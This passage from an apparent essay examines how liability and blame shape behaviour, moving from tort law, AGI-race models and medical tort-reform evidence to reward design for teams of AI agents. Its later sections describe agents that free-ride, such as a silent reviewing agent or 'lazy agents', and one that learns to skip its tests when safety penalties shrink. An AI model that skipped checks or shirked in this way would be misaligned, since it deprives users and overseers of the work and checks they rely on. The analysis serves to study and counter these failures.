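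Weil argues in his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American law would have to change for his proposal to work, because it currently requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He favours strict liability, which requires no such proof. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability acts directly on the core problem.

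### A charge of twice the harm

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains V. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

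leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Each rival deploys if leading is better than following. The harm from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so a rival deploys once V is above I/π, however large D is. When the harm to both rivals is counted, deployment is worthwhile only if V is above [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. If I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 100, the rivals deploy once V reaches 11.1 but should wait until it reaches 33.3. Below 22.2, even the leader expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls the range from 11.1 to 22.2 the "suicide region".

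Tan's double liability rule would charge the leader an extra 2D if its system turned out to be unsafe. In the example, the charge is 200, which raises the threshold for deployment to 33.3. A charge of D, or 100, would cover the harm to the rival but raise the threshold only to 22.2. This isn't enough because the leader's own loss of D doesn't deter it from deploying. It expects to suffer that loss even if it waits, because its rival will then deploy.

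The leader is in much the same position as one of the two polluters. It could argue that its rival would have deployed an equally dangerous system, so its own decision made no difference. Under a but-for test, that argument could reduce the leader's liability to zero. Tan's rule avoids this by comparing deployment with a world in which neither of them deploys.

Nobody could collect after a global catastrophe, so Tan would have developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This rule doesn't quite match the formula for 2D, which assumes that the leader pays only if its system is unsafe. If the leader always loses its deposit when it deploys without a certificate, it would be enough for the deposit to equal the expected harm, which is 2(1 − π)D, or 20 in the example.

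Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold, and the rule could be more useful for severe disasters that people would survive. A leader might also decide that lasting dominance is worth the deposit, so Tan suggests combining the charge with an agreement to share the winner's gains. The model assumes that the rivals are equally exposed to the catastrophe and equally good at safety, and that some authority can make both pay. The last assumption is hard to accept for Tan's main example, the race between the United States and China.

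### Unfairness, collusion and false claims

A group penalty punishes careful agents for a colleague's carelessness. In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2024) show that this unfairness can make the penalty ineffective. In their model, a manager promises each team member a bonus and sees only whether the team succeeds. She dislikes punishing anyone who isn't responsible for a failure. At most one member can be responsible, because once someone has ruined the project, nobody can expect the others to rescue it.

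If four team members are equally likely to have caused a failure, the probability that any one of them is responsible is at most one quarter. A manager who dislikes unjust punishment enough will then pay all four bonuses despite the failure. The members foresee this and do too little. Li and Schnedler find that the manager can solve the problem by naming one member responsible in advance and protecting the others from punishment. The named member then has a reason to ask the others for help, though this works only if they respond.

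Marginal contribution is harder to criticize as unfair, because each agent pays only for what it could have prevented. The four agents on the graph might still object to paying a total of 360 for a loss of 90. A defender could reply that each of them could have prevented the whole loss for 20.

Collusion is a harder objection to answer. The four agents would together pay up to 360 to hide a loss of 90. The outsider who collects the money also gains from the loss, and might secretly pay an agent to be careless. But agents can also gain by agreeing to cause harm when total charges are too low. For example, the two polluters together owe 60 under the but-for test, while taking care would cost them 98. A court would hold them jointly liable if it discovered such an agreement, but Lando and Schweizer note that it may not be able to.

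Overcharging also gives victims a reason to exaggerate or invent losses if they receive the money, since someone who loses 90 and collects 360 ends up 270 better off. Courts sometimes refuse to let victims profit from damages, especially in civil-law countries such as France and Germany. The state could collect the excess instead, but the victim and the injurers would then gain by settling privately for some amount between 90 and 360. The injurers would pay less than the full charge, so their marginal penalty would fall.

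### Incentives without overcharging

A negligence standard may avoid the need to overcharge if a court can observe each agent's care. The two polluters take care if the careless pay for exactly the harm they cause and the careful pay nothing. But the court must also know what proper care is, and an outsider often can't see how the members of a team behave.

Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, adds to Holmström's team model a partner who can observe at least one of the others. A team of three or more can then reach the best result while still dividing all of its output among the partners.

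Suppose Ann can see Bob's work but not Carl's. Before anyone knows the team's output, she reports on what she has seen. If she reports a problem and output falls short, Bob gets nothing and Carl receives what Bob would have earned. If she reports no problem and output falls short, Carl gets nothing and Bob receives the money. Ann loses most of her share whenever output falls short, so she can't gain by neglecting her work and blaming Bob. She keeps a small payment that is slightly larger if she correctly predicts a shortfall, so she has a reason to report honestly.

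The scheme requires output to depend only on the partners' conduct, not on luck. It also generally fails with only two partners, because whatever one loses must go to the other. If the reviewing agent in the software case reported on the coding agent under such a scheme, it could neglect its own checks, blame the code and collect the coding agent's share.

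## The case for lighter liability, and what studies of legal reform show

Critics of heavy liability argue that agents who fear blame spend money on needless precautions, give up useful work and hide their mistakes. On this view, everyone might be better off if agents paid for only part of the harm they cause.

The usual example is defensive medicine. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests that a patient doesn't need, or turn away patients whose treatment is risky. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that patients have sued 31% of American doctors at some point in their careers, although more than 70% of the suits led to no payment. Insurance usually covers the damages, but a suit also takes up the doctor's time, causes worry and harms the doctor's reputation.

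Liability can stop useful work when outsiders get much of the benefit. Suppose a company runs an AI tool that finds security faults in free software. The tool is worth 15 to the company and 40 to the software's other users, and it does 20 of expected harm. If the company must pay for all the harm, it will shut the tool down, even though the tool does far more good than harm. Halving the damages would keep the tool running, but would also halve the company's incentive to make it safer. A subsidy of 10 would keep it running without weakening that incentive, so lighter liability is the better remedy only where a subsidy is impractical.

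### Two factories on a lake

Sharing liability can itself be inefficient, even when total damages equal the harm. In the main example in Guttel, Procaccia and Winter's *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, two factories discharge waste into a lake. Each can stop its discharge with a filter that costs 6, and contamination of the lake does harm of 10.

Suppose the lake becomes contaminated only if both factories discharge waste. One filter is then enough to protect it, and is worth installing because it costs 6 and prevents 10 in damage. But if the factories split the damages equally, each pays only 5 when neither installs a filter, so neither will spend 6 on one. This is a known way that sharing a loss weakens each team member's incentive to prevent it.

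Now suppose the waste from either factory is enough to contaminate the lake. Prevention takes both filters, which cost 12, so it is cheaper to let the harm happen and compensate the victims. Under strict liability, the factories face these costs:

| | B installs a filter | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A installs a filter | A pays 6, B pays 6 | A pays 6, B pays 10 |
| A does nothing | A pays 10, B pays 6 | A pays 5, B pays 5 |

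If B does nothing, A also does best by doing nothing. But if B installs a filter, A becomes the only polluter and would owe the whole 10, so it installs one too. There are two Nash equilibria, and in the one where both install filters, the factories spend 12 to prevent a harm of 10.

A factory may choose the filter simply because it is unsure what the other factory will do. If A thinks B has a probability p of installing one, doing nothing costs A 5 + 5p on average. This is more than 6 when p is above 0.2, so A will buy a filter it doesn't want if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B will buy one.

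A negligence rule can lead to the same waste. Courts often ask whether a defendant left out a precaution that would have been worth its cost, given what everyone else did. If neither factory has a filter, neither is negligent, because two filters cost more than the harm. But once B has needlessly installed one, A could prevent a harm of 10 for only 6, so a court would find A negligent if it didn't. In this example, A would buy a filter only if it were more confident that B would too, because doing nothing costs A 10p on average, which is more than 6 only if p is above 0.6.

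Guttel and colleagues show that the problem under negligence depends on precautions that can't be adjusted gradually, such as installing a filter. If firms could adjust their care in tiny steps, each would cut back a little in response to the other until both reached the best level. Fine adjustment doesn't help under strict liability, where the firms in their continuous-care model always take too much care.

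### Substitutes and complements

Two precautions are substitutes if one makes the other less useful, and complements if one makes the other more useful. Two filters that protect a lake are substitutes if one is enough, because the second adds nothing. They are complements if the lake needs both, because the first does nothing by itself and adding the second prevents all the harm. Shared liability tends to produce too little care when precautions are substitutes and can produce too much when they are complements.

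In the software case, the agents' care is complementary overall, because the coding agent's best conduct prevents more of the loss if the reviewing agent also does its best. Individual precautions can still be substitutes, since the coding agent has less need to avoid a particular kind of fault if the reviewing agent catches it.

Changing how the factories share the damages can't remove the wasteful equilibrium. A factory with a filter has not polluted the lake, so it owes nothing however the damages are divided. The other factory would owe everything if it polluted, so it will pay 6 for a filter to avoid paying 10 in damages.

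The shares can still determine whether a better equilibrium exists. Suppose the filters cost 4 and 8 instead of 6 each. With equal shares, the factory with the cheaper filter always installs it, because 4 is less than 5. The other then pays 8 to avoid owing 10, so the only equilibrium is the wasteful one in which both install filters. With shares of 3 and 7, neither factory would install a filter if it expected the other not to, but both would if each expected the other to install one.

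Guttel and colleagues propose an "excessive-care defence" that removes the wasteful equilibrium. It applies if a defendant can show that the precaution it failed to take would have been worthwhile only because someone else had taken too much care. With this defence, factory A would owe nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, A would pay the victims 10 and recover 5 from B. B's filter would then cost B 11 in total, so B would have no reason to install it. Even if B installed it, A would pay only 5 by doing nothing, so A would not spend 6 on a filter of its own.

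Guttel and colleagues accept that charging B for pollution it prevented on its own side departs from ordinary legal principles, but they point out that B's filter would otherwise double A's liability. The defence also places a heavy burden on the defendant, who must show that for every combination of precautions that includes its own, there is a cheaper combination that doesn't, counting expected harm as a cost. With ten defendants who each either take a precaution or don't, 512 combinations include any given precaution.

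Their full proposal, the "Efficient Strict Liability" rule, also deals with too little care. If any injurers were negligent, only they share the damages. If none were, the damages are shared by everyone who caused the harm and anyone whom the excessive-care defence treats as a cause. The victim receives full compensation either way. Suppose one filter is enough and A's costs slightly less than B's. If neither factory buys a filter, only A is negligent and it owes the whole 10, so A buys one. Guttel and colleagues prove that the best combination of precautions is the only equilibrium under this rule.

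The factories could also solve the problem themselves by agreeing not to install filters. At present, a court might refuse to enforce such a contract because it looks like an agreement to commit a tort.

### When careless injurers pay a larger share

Courts often divide damages in proportion to how risky each injurer's conduct was. In *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, Guttel and Leshem (2014) show that under strict liability this rule can produce either too little care or too much, even though it seems fair and likely to encourage care. An injurer who takes more care reduces the expected harm, but also shifts part of the remaining liability onto the others.

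In their example, two manufacturers each make one component of a product. A component is defective with probability 2/3 if its maker is careless and 1/3 if careful. Care costs each maker 16, and an accident causes harm of 90. They first assume that an accident happens only if both components are defective, which makes the precautions substitutes. If one defective component is enough to cause an accident, the precautions are complements.

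| Who takes care | Expected harm if both must fail | Total cost | Expected harm if one failure is enough | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| One | 20 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| Both | 10 | 42 | 50 | 82 |

If harm occurs only when both components fail, it is best for one maker to take care. If neither does, each expects to pay 20. If only one does, it pays 16 for its care plus a third of the remaining 20, or 6.67, for a total of 22.67. This is more than 20, so neither maker takes care.

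If one failure is enough to cause harm, it is best for neither maker to take care, and each would then pay 40. But a maker that alone takes care pays only 39.33, which is a third of the 70 in liability plus 16 for care. The other maker would then pay two thirds of the liability, or 46.67, so it does better by taking care too. Both end up paying 41 because each tried to shift some of its liability onto the other.

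Guttel and Leshem conclude that, compared with proportional division, the shares of damages should favour careful injurers when precautions are substitutes and careless injurers when precautions are complements. In the example with complements, an equal split is enough, because a maker that alone took care would pay 35 plus 16, or 51, so neither would take care alone. In the example with substitutes, a court could get one maker to take care by making it liable for less than a fifth of the damages.

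A better division of damages works for manufacturers but not for factories, because a careful manufacturer may still make a defective component and have to share the damages, whereas a factory that installs a filter is no longer liable. But a court that favoured the careless firm to prevent waste would have to explain to the more careful one why it was paying more than its proportional share. Guttel and Leshem accept that efficiency and fairness conflict in such cases.

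Under a negligence rule, the way damages are split between injurers does not affect how much care they take if courts set the right standard. Suppose each of two injurers can prevent a harm of 100 for 20, and one of them would bear 90% of the damages. That injurer takes care to avoid paying 90. Because it is not negligent, the other would owe the whole 100 if it were careless, so it takes care too.

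### Lighter for one defendant, heavier for another

The main alternative to joint and several liability is several liability, also called proportionate liability. Each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim can no longer collect everything from one of them. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* explains that victims must find and sue everyone responsible, and often fail to recover the whole loss.

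Guttel and colleagues count nearly 40 American states that have changed their rules for cases with multiple injurers, mostly by moving away from joint and several liability. Supporters argued that joint liability made defendants pay for other people's faults and so led them to take too much care. But a reform that reduces one defendant's liability can increase another's.

Suppose a hospital and an independent doctor together cause harm of 100, and the doctor bears 80% of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full 100 from the hospital. The hospital can claim 80 back from the doctor, but suppose it succeeds only half the time. On average, the hospital bears 60 and the doctor 40. Under several liability, the patient can collect only 20 from the hospital and must pursue the doctor for the other 80. If she succeeds, the hospital bears 20 instead of 60, and the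 doctor bears 80 instead of 40.

This increase disappears if the doctor has neither money nor insurance. The hospital then pays 20 instead of 100, the doctor still pays nothing, and the patient loses 80. If the hospital could always recover what the doctor owed it, the reform would not change what either defendant pays.

In 1995, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act introduced proportionate liability into American lawsuits over misleading company accounts. With some exceptions, an auditor that didn't knowingly break the law now owes investors only its own share of their losses. For auditors, this is close to a simple reduction in liability. If the managers who committed a fraud can't pay for it, the change moves losses from auditors to investors and gives the managers no extra reason to be honest.

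Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, show that neither joint and several liability nor several liability always leads to better conduct when some defendants are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe). Suppose two firms together cause harm of 100. One has no assets, and the other has assets of 60 and can halve the harm by spending 15. Joint and several liability gives the second firm no reason to take care, because it loses all 60 whether it is careless and owes 100, or spends 15 on care and owes 50 with only 45 left. Under several liability with equal shares, it would lose 50 if careless and 40 if careful (15 on care and 25 in damages), so it takes care.

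A firm with ample assets has a stronger incentive to reduce harm under joint and several liability than under several liability. Because it pays for all the harm, it would spend up to 50 to halve it, compared with 25 under several liability. However, Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. This effect occurs over a wider range of assets under joint and several liability, because the remaining firm owes more.

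The choice may also depend on whether the defendants can influence each other. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* favours joint and several liability where one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor can supervise its subcontractors. It suggests proportionate liability may be better where the parties act independently.

### Births before and after legal reform

Some of the most detailed evidence on whether such reforms change conduct comes from childbirth. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) used American birth certificates from 1989 to 2001. Its main sample has 2,392,793 births, a random tenth of those in states that changed at least one of four liability laws. The study compared births in the same counties before and after each change, adjusting for national changes over time, each state's trend, and the mother's age, education and other characteristics.

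Among the reforms Currie and MacLeod studied, one limited joint and several liability, so that a defendant could owe all the damages only if it bore at least half the fault. Another capped noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. Currie and MacLeod expected the two reforms to have opposite effects, because a cap makes mistakes cheaper for a doctor, while a limit on joint liability makes it harder for the doctor to leave the hospital to pay the damages.

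| Outcome | Average rate | Change after limit on joint liability | Change after cap on noneconomic damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 21.7% | −1.74 points | +1.20 points |
| Preventable complications | 26.5% | −3.49 points | +1.59 points |

Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding and problems with anaesthesia, fell by about 13% after limits on joint liability and rose by about 6% after caps on damages. Neither reform had a clear effect on complications that doctors can hardly prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. This suggests that the results reflect doctors' conduct rather than a change in the patients. The reforms also had no clear effect on a standard score of newborn health.

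Caesarean sections rose after caps on damages, the opposite of what the theory of defensive medicine predicts. Currie and MacLeod attribute the rise to the fee for a caesarean, which is about twice the fee for a normal delivery. If doctors perform some of these operations for the money or to save time, fear of a lawsuit discourages them, and a cap weakens that fear.

The findings on caps are fragile. States often changed several laws together, and when Currie and MacLeod analysed each law separately, the effect of caps shrank to 0.40 points for caesarean sections and −0.09 points for complications, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The caesarean result also depended on allowing for a separate trend in each state. The fall in complications after limits on joint liability was more robust. It was still 2.38 points when they analysed that law alone, although only seven states changed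 it during the period.

Some further support comes from reforms that courts struck down. When a court overturns a reform, the older rule applies even to injuries that happened while the reform was in force, so doctors who expect this have a reason to change their conduct early. In the year before courts overturned limits on joint liability, preventable complications rose by 2.45 points. Currie and MacLeod found no such early response to new laws, which don't apply to past injuries.

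It is less certain that limits on joint liability increased doctors' own exposure, because Currie and MacLeod assume this and did not measure how much each doctor stood to lose. If the reform reduced it, the fall in complications would be evidence for lighter liability. The opposite effect of caps supports Currie and MacLeod's reading, but it is the weaker of the two results.

Later research found a similar result for joint liability. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007. He found that preventable complications fell after reforms of joint and several liability and rose after caps on punitive damages. Results for caps on noneconomic damages were mixed. The two studies cover overlapping periods and may reflect some of the same legal changes, so they are not fully independent.

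*Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) extends the argument beyond medicine and shows that such reforms can lead judgment-proof agents to take more care. It also provides evidence that accidental death rates in the United States fell as states reformed joint and several liability. Death rates combine many kinds of accidents, however, so we can't tell from them which defendants became more careful.

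### Do caps on damages make patients less safe?

A cap is a more direct test of leniency than a limit on joint liability because it doesn't shift the burden to another defendant. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on noneconomic damages were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. The abstract of an earlier version, which the advocacy group Public Citizen published, describes a comparison of five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with control states. Zabinski and Black measured safety with a US health agency's indicators of injuries to hospital patients. The published article reports the effect for certain non-fatal injuries.

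Five states is a small sample, and other changes in those states might have affected the results. Better record-keeping is another possible explanation. Staff who have less to fear from lawsuits may record injuries they would once have left out, which would make the hospital's care look worse even if it hadn't changed.

Lakdawalla and Seabury (2009), in *The Welfare Effects of Medical Malpractice Liability*, estimate that malpractice liability modestly reduces patient deaths. They think the value of the lives saved probably exceeds what liability adds to medical costs, so they doubt that reducing liability would be worthwhile. This conclusion depends on the monetary value one puts on a life.

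Courtemanche and Garuccio review more than 100 pieces of evidence and reach a more favourable view of caps on noneconomic damages. They conclude that caps generally reduce the use of medical services, apart from diagnostic tests and obstetrics, without making patients worse off, and infer that doctors had been providing some unnecessary care. They also conclude that caps increase the supply of doctors, which supports the argument that liability drives out useful activity.

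Caps on damages seem to reduce doctors' legal risk. In the stronger studies of caps and of tort reform in general, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of lower risk from claims and premiums, three of no clear effect and none of higher risk. The evidence on unnecessary tests is less consistent. One study found that caps led doctors to order fewer X-rays and similar scans, while another found that caps on noneconomic damages increased spending on imaging for older patients.

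Counting findings in this way has limits, because a study that finds no clear effect may have too little data to detect one. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge this, and add that few of the studies correct for a recently understood bias that arises when states adopt laws at different times. A hospital association funded their review. Their conclusion may be compatible with that of Zabinski and Black, because a cap could increase certain injuries in hospital without visibly affecting the broader outcomes that most studies measure.

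Military hospitals provide a more extreme test. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study by Frakes and Gruber (2019) of American doctors who treat active-duty soldiers on military bases. The soldiers cannot sue these doctors for malpractice, but their families can, which makes the families a natural comparison group. Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from suits reduced the number of diagnostic procedures.

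This shows that doctors respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but doing fewer tests is an improvement only if the skipped tests were not worth their cost. Military doctors who are immune from lawsuits also still have superiors who can discipline them for carelessness or block a promotion, so the result can't show how doctors would behave if nobody could hold them to account.

### Forgiving mistakes that people report

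The case for leniency may be strongest when nobody else is likely to discover a mistake. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, but no accident follows. The penalty is 10, and the authorities have a 5% chance of finding out on their own. The pilot's expected penalty is 0.5 for staying silent and 10 for reporting the mistake, so the pilot stays silent and other pilots can't learn from it.

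If the authorities forgive reported mistakes, the pilot can report without being penalised. The expected penalty for the mistake falls from 0.5 to zero, which is a small loss of deterrence. If the chance of discovery were 60%, forgiveness would remove an expected penalty of 6, so a report would have to be much more valuable to offset the lost deterrence. Forgiveness therefore makes most sense for errors that are hard to detect and that other people can learn from.

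The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked along these lines in the United States since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, doesn't receive reports that identify the sender. If the agency learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation within ten days.

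The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. It is also unavailable to anyone the agency has found in violation during the previous five years. These exceptions keep the penalty in place for the choices it is most likely to influence. A pilot considering a deliberate violation can't plan to escape punishment by reporting it afterwards.

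Forgiveness clearly can increase reporting. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected people who reported aviation incidents, its air traffic controllers filed many times more reports than before. The effect on accidents is harder to establish. More reports can mean that people are making more mistakes or are more willing to admit them. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning systems have also improved.

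Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful whatever the regulator does, because they are on board. Forgiveness is riskier when the person who makes the mistake is safe from its consequences.

### Applying the evidence to AI companies

The medical studies suggest that professionals respond to liability even when insurance pays the damages. Currie and MacLeod note that American doctors' premiums depend on their specialty and area, not on their own record, so the main threats to them are the suit itself and the damage to their reputation. An AI company may also care about its reputation, but if it pays its own damages, it might respond more strongly to a change in liability than an insured doctor does. A company that could never pay for a disaster might respond less.

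The evidence on births has little bearing on how liability affects the amount of risky activity, because doctors don't decide how many babies are born. An AI company does decide how many systems to release and what to let them do. The findings on the supply of doctors are more relevant, but more doctors entering a state is very different from a company releasing a new kind of AI system.

Medicine also has established standards of care and millions of similar cases. Complications are common enough for researchers to detect a change of a few percentage points, but the same methods could not detect a small change in the risk of a rare catastrophe, even if that change mattered far more. A law that shielded AI developers from all lawsuits would go further than any of the caps in these studies. The closest precedent in the studies is the immunity of military doctors, who work under a chain of command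 that AI companies don't have.

Applying the results on shared liability to AI requires knowing how the parties' precautions interact. If a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and the deployer also screens them, either company can stop a given request. The precautions are substitutes, so sharing liability is likely to leave both companies with too little reason to act. If the deployer can stop an accident only by acting on warnings that the developer has built into the system, the precautions are complements. Each company might then pay for safeguards mainly because it fears being the only one without them.

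Blame-free reporting may suit some failures of AI systems, since a company can often find near misses in its own logs that no outsider would notice. Aviation's exceptions would matter just as much. A company that reported an unexpected fault could escape a penalty, but one that released a system despite knowing about a fault would lose that protection, as a pilot does for breaking a rule on purpose.

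## Whether AI agents respond to blame

Doctors, pilots and companies can lose money, time or reputation when someone blames them. An AI agent usually owns nothing, and many exist only for the length of one task. Blame affects such an agent only if someone links the blame to something that shapes the agent's behaviour.

### Training, instructions and resources

Developers can use blame as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns a higher reward becomes more likely, so a developer can subtract an agent's blame from its reward. The penalty takes effect after the run is over, when training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Every later copy of the model has the changed weights, so the agent doesn't have to persist from one task to the next, but the developer has to keep training the same weights.

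A company that uses an agent can also state a consequence in the agent's instructions, such as the fine for breaking a rule. This works without the agent remembering earlier tasks, because the instructions are part of its current input. The agent also doesn't have to bear the penalty itself.

Another possible penalty is to take away an agent's computing time, money, access or work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes limiting what an agent may do, excluding it from the network in which agents deal with one another, and giving it a score that makes it less likely to be chosen for valuable transactions. Such a loss deters an agent only if the agent still exists in some form when the loss occurs and its goals depend on what it loses.

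For blame to affect an agent, the agent's record must also follow it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a penalty of λk, where k reflects an agent's past violations. If λ is 2, an agent with a k of 3 receives an extra penalty of 6, while a new copy with a clean record receives none. However, even if no agent responds to the threat of losing work, a company can improve results by moving work from the models it blames for failures to more careful ones.

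### Learning from a shared reward

When several agents train together, credit assignment means dividing the reward among the agents as well as over time, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, notes. Suppose a coding agent and a reviewing agent earn these team rewards:

| | Reviewing agent checks | Reviewing agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent is careful | 100 | 95 |
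| Coding agent is careless | 60 | 20 |

If the coding agent is careful and the reviewing agent stays silent, a shared reward gives each of them 95. A successful run then makes both the coding agent's care and the reviewing agent's silence more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this kind of free-riding among the open problems in training teams of language models.

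A shared reward doesn't dilute incentives the way splitting a loss does. If the reviewing agent starts checking, its own reward rises by the team's whole gain, from 95 to 100. But that gain is hard to detect. Suppose luck and the other agents' choices make the team's reward vary with a standard deviation of 30. To estimate the value of checking with a standard error of 2.5, half the true gain, the developer would need 288 runs with a check and 288 without. With fewer runs, chance could easily push the reviewing agent away from checking.

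A check is also worth less when the coding agent is careful (5) than when it is careless (40). If the coding agent quickly learns to be careful, the reviewing agent may never have much incentive to check. Researchers call an agent that contributes little and relies on the others a "lazy agent". *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem both in older multi-agent systems and in teams of language models.

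### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

A difference reward compares the team's result with what would have happened if one agent had acted otherwise:

reward of i = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, with i's action replaced by a default)

Here G is the team's reward. Wolpert and Tumer proposed rewards of this kind in 2001. In the example, the coding agent's default is to be careless and the reviewing agent's is to stay silent.

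| What the agents did | Shared reward | Coding agent's difference reward | Reviewing agent's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful code, no check | 95 | 95 − 20 = 75 | 95 − 95 = 0 |
| Careful code, check | 100 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 95 = 5 |
| Careless code, check | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 20 = 40 |

A silent reviewing agent now gets nothing. When it checks careful code, its reward rises by 5, as much as the team's, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent did. Marginal contribution works the same way, except that it compares an agent's conduct with its best conduct rather than with a default.

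The difference rewards don't add up to the team's reward, but this doesn't matter in training. Holmström's teams needed an outsider to pay or collect the difference between the charges and the loss. A developer can take that role at no cost because the rewards are only numbers.

The main difficulty in assigning blame is finding out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that earlier researchers assumed this required special access to the environment. COMA, a method from 2018, therefore averaged over the actions an agent could have taken at a single step. In a team of language models, the written record may contain everything that affects what happens next. If it does, the developer can change one message, rerun the team from that point and observe the result.

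Rerunning a long task for every message takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* reduces this by choosing comparisons that fit each agent's role and the order in which the agents communicate, and it can often calculate them from text that the training run has already produced. Shapley values are even harder to compute for large teams, because an exact calculation for 100 agents involves about 10^30 groups. Some choices also leave nothing to rerun. For example, if the agent in charge decides not to create a helper, there is no record of what that helper would have done.

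Other researchers measure how strongly an agent's message influences later decisions, for example by generating alternative messages or stopping later agents from attending to the message. Influence is only a rough guide to contribution, since an agent that misleads other agents is also influential.

### When smaller penalties change what an agent learns

Subtracting the same amount from the reward in every run doesn't change what an agent learns on average. Suppose an agent chooses action a with probability π(a) and receives reward R(a). A common training method adjusts the weights by

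expected update = sum over a of R(a) × ∇π(a)

where ∇π(a) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of a fastest. Subtracting a constant b from every reward changes this sum by −b × (sum of ∇π(a)). The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. The terms ∇π(a) therefore add up to zero, and b has no effect.

The constant can still affect how noisy training is. *The Trace Is the State* describes work that traced unstable training to using one baseline for agents whose rewards followed different patterns.

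Shrinking a safety penalty while leaving the task reward alone is another matter. Suppose an agent gains 4 in task reward by skipping its tests and finishing early, but skipping them adds 10 to its expected safety penalty. If the developer multiplies the penalty by k, testing is better for the agent by

10k − 4

At k = 1 the advantage is 6, so the agent learns to test. At k = 0.5 the advantage is only 1, so the agent learns to test about six times more slowly, other things being equal. At k = 0.3 it is −1, so the agent learns to skip the tests. Halving both k and the task reward would halve the update relative to k = 1 without changing its direction.

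### Free-riding without team training

Language models can also free-ride in teams that nobody has trained together. Researchers often study free-riding with a public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token that a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 to every player, or 1.6 to the group, so a player gains 0.6 by keeping a token instead of contributing it. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one withholds everything while the others contribute everything, it ends with 44 and they each end with 24.

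*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that language models trained to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games. The study counts an agent as a free-rider if it contributes 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens. Each round, agents choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Agents pay to impose sanctions, so they may also prefer to leave the punishing to others.

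Teo ran repeated cooperation games on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 360 combinations of settings. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and then less each round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, even in the last round, when withholding carries no further risk. Teo concludes that these models settle on a level of cooperation that fits the type of game and don't revise it as the game goes on. If so, penalising an agent during a task may have little effect on what it does later in that task.

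This may not hold for other models. Teo describes a study by Affonso (2026) in which 25 models did stop cooperating in the last round of games of known length. Those models seem to have taken into account that nobody could respond to their final move.

### How often the right agent gets the blame

Any penalty has to reach the agent at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 teams of language models. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

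Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest decisive error. If the coding agent introduces a fault and the reviewing agent misses it, they would blame the coding agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewing agent. A high score on either benchmark therefore means agreement with that benchmark's convention about blame.

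Zhang and colleagues asked language models to identify which agent made the mistake, and at which step, by reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

Results have improved considerably since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Software assembled some of the teams in the benchmark, and engineers designed the other system by hand.

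| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, hand-designed system | Step, hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
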